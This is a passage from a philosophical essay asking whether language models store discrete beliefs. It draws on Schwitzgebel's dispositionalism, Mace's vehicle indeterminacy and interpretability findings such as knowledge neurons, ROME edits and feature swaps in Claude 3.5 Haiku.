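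He sees two ways to respond. One is to accept that recall is only a helpful way of looking at some matrices, and that there is no further fact about whether they recall anything. His account would still be useful for explaining models, but it would be a poor reply to Ramsey. If whether a matrix stores the Jordan fact is only a matter of interpretation, it is hard to insist that the model really used that fact on a particular occasion.

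His other option is to find a measurable difference, such as his ratio of the largest incoming weight to the total. He proposes calculating it for many output features and looking at the distribution. Two distinct clusters would suggest that recall and recognition are different kinds of operation. A smooth spread would count against the more ambitious version of his account, but it wouldn't rule out stored associations, since the ratio is low for any output feature that thousands of subjects share.

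The association must also have the right content. To count as the belief that Merkel's mother tongue is German, a link from Merkel would need to lead to a direction for *speaking German as a mother tongue*, or something elsewhere in the model would have to supply the relation. A link to a general "German" direction isn't enough by itself. Recall of most facts also seems to take several layers, so the belief might be a chain of associations, none of which expresses the fact by itself. If the swap experiment described above showed that one general association produces both Merkel's language and her nationality, that would be a serious problem for treating such associations as individual beliefs.

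### Schwitzgebel on belief without stored items

In a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich said the 1990 argument had two premises, the first being that common sense takes beliefs to be functionally discrete states. Budding, Chalmers and Beckmann mostly discuss what networks contain. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel challenges the idea that having a belief depends on discrete stored items.

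On his view, which is about people, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. His 2022 blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* gives the example of someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge. They tend to go to the fridge if they want a beer, and to feel surprised if they find none. We can't infer from this whether a sentence-like item with that content exists anywhere in their head.

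In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues against the view that each ordinary belief requires a stored representation, that this representation is normally either present or absent, and that people act and reason by activating specific representations and not others. These requirements are close to the separability and causal-role tests. His main objection is that we have far too many beliefs to store each one separately. In his example, Cynthia knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door, so she also believes that there are fewer than five, that there are fewer than 100, that there is some cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. With nine details that can each take ten values, she has a billion beliefs about beer. Storing even 1% of them separately would take ten million representations.

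The usual reply is that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. Schwitzgebel answers that this standard counts too many things as beliefs. People who know that a number is divisible by three only if its digits add up to a multiple of three can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by three, but most don't believe it until they do the sum. He also thinks no evidence supports a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs, and that it is hard to see how anyone could realistically test for one.

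The problem also applies to language models. A model that outputs "German" when asked for Merkel's mother tongue will presumably also output "no" when asked whether that language is Finnish, Swahili or Portuguese, and nobody thinks the model stores a separate item for each "no". Anyone who counts stored facts as triples of subject, relation and object assumes that we already know which facts are stored and which are derived.

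The distinction between stored and derived answers looks untestable in people, but researchers can test it to some extent in a transformer. Swapping the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer about the capital, as we would expect if the model had derived "Austin". But the model also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin, as if it had stored the answer too. This result supports Schwitzgebel's suspicion that the distinction isn't sharp.

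Two other findings also suit Schwitzgebel. After a ROME edit, a model may give the new location of the Space Needle but not name the Space Needle when asked about landmarks in that place. On his view, the model has only part of the pattern of dispositions, and we need not decide whether it *really* believes the new fact. Schwitzgebel also complains that his opponents do not allow for a representation to be "23% present". The theorem of Garcia and colleagues lets us describe a crowded layer as a sum in which each fact's own term supplies only a fraction of the output for that fact, such as a fifth. The model may not store facts this way, but the description shows how a representation could literally be partly present.

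Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum criticize Schwitzgebel's account in *Against dispositionalism*. They hold that beliefs are relations to structured representations, and that general laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relations count as beliefs. Suppose two people, or two models, had the same dispositions about Austin, but one had stored the answer and the other derived it through Texas. If this difference reliably predicted what each would forget after damage, or how each would respond to a correction, the distinction Schwitzgebel calls useless would help explain their behavior. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's approach suggests that such a finding would count against his account.

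If Schwitzgebel is right that there is often no fact about which specific beliefs led someone to act, Clouseau's inference may not have come from his belief about the hotel any more than from his belief about the train. Ramsey and colleagues think that common sense assumes there usually is such a fact. Schwitzgebel can save beliefs from their argument only by giving up something they take to be part of our ordinary idea of a belief.

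### Several candidates for one memory

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with engrams, the lasting changes in a brain that store a memory. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace asks what physical thing carries a memory's content, which he calls the memory's *vehicle*. Different theories propose molecules, synapses or groups of neurons.

She separates two difficulties. First, the boundaries of each candidate are unclear and often depend on the precision of the instrument. If researchers add a few neurons to a group, it isn't obvious whether they have described the same vehicle more accurately or picked out a different one. Second, several candidates may be present at once, and experiments can't determine which carries the memory, partly because an intervention in a brain changes many things together.

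Mace discusses only brains, but the first difficulty is easy to recognize in work on transformers.

| Candidate | What determines its size | What it has turned out to be specific to |
|---|---|---|
| A window of MLP layers | The width the researcher chooses | Facts about subjects, as a class |
| Knowledge neurons | A threshold adjusted to give two to five per fact | Partly a fact, partly its relation |
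| An entity cell | A score that selects one neuron | A subject |
| A transcoder feature | Largely the size of the dictionary | Often a subject or topic |
| A weight component | The training of the decomposition | So far, grammar, punctuation and topics |

In four of the five rows, the researcher's method largely determines the candidate's size. Weight components depend somewhat less on the method, since their number hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many.

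The second difficulty should be easier to overcome in a transformer. Researchers can change one activation, freeze the others, and repeat the same run as often as they like, whereas neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain still while they change one synapse. Yet methods that should agree still often disagree. Tracing and editing pointed to much the same layers in LLaDA but to noticeably different ones in Dream.

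Mace describes these indeterminacies as gaps in our knowledge. Ramsey and colleagues made the stronger claim that, for Network A, it makes *no sense* to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role. If we merely don't know which of five candidates carries the Merkel fact, the question still makes sense and may have an answer. Much of the disagreement about where transformers store facts is uncertainty of this kind, which does not support eliminativism.

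In the comments under her article, Mace lists the criteria that neuroscientists use in practice. A candidate should be active when the memory is, impairing it should impair the behaviour, and recreating it should produce the behaviour. The hypothesis should also fit the other data, and in some cases the candidate should persist over time. The Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B meets these criteria fairly well, though the suppression test reversed its output instead of just removing it. But it is a candidate for the vehicle of *Obama*, and no unit has met the criteria as well for a single fact about him.

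Mace thinks the problems in neuroscience are a good reason to be pragmatic about vehicles and choose whichever description serves the purpose at hand. For transformers, that would be premature. Suppose a weight decomposition, a deletion that retraining doesn't reverse, and a record of what was active in the intact run all picked out the same component for Merkel's mother tongue. If this happened in several models, researchers would have good reason to say they had found the vehicle of that fact, and pragmatism about it would be hard to defend.
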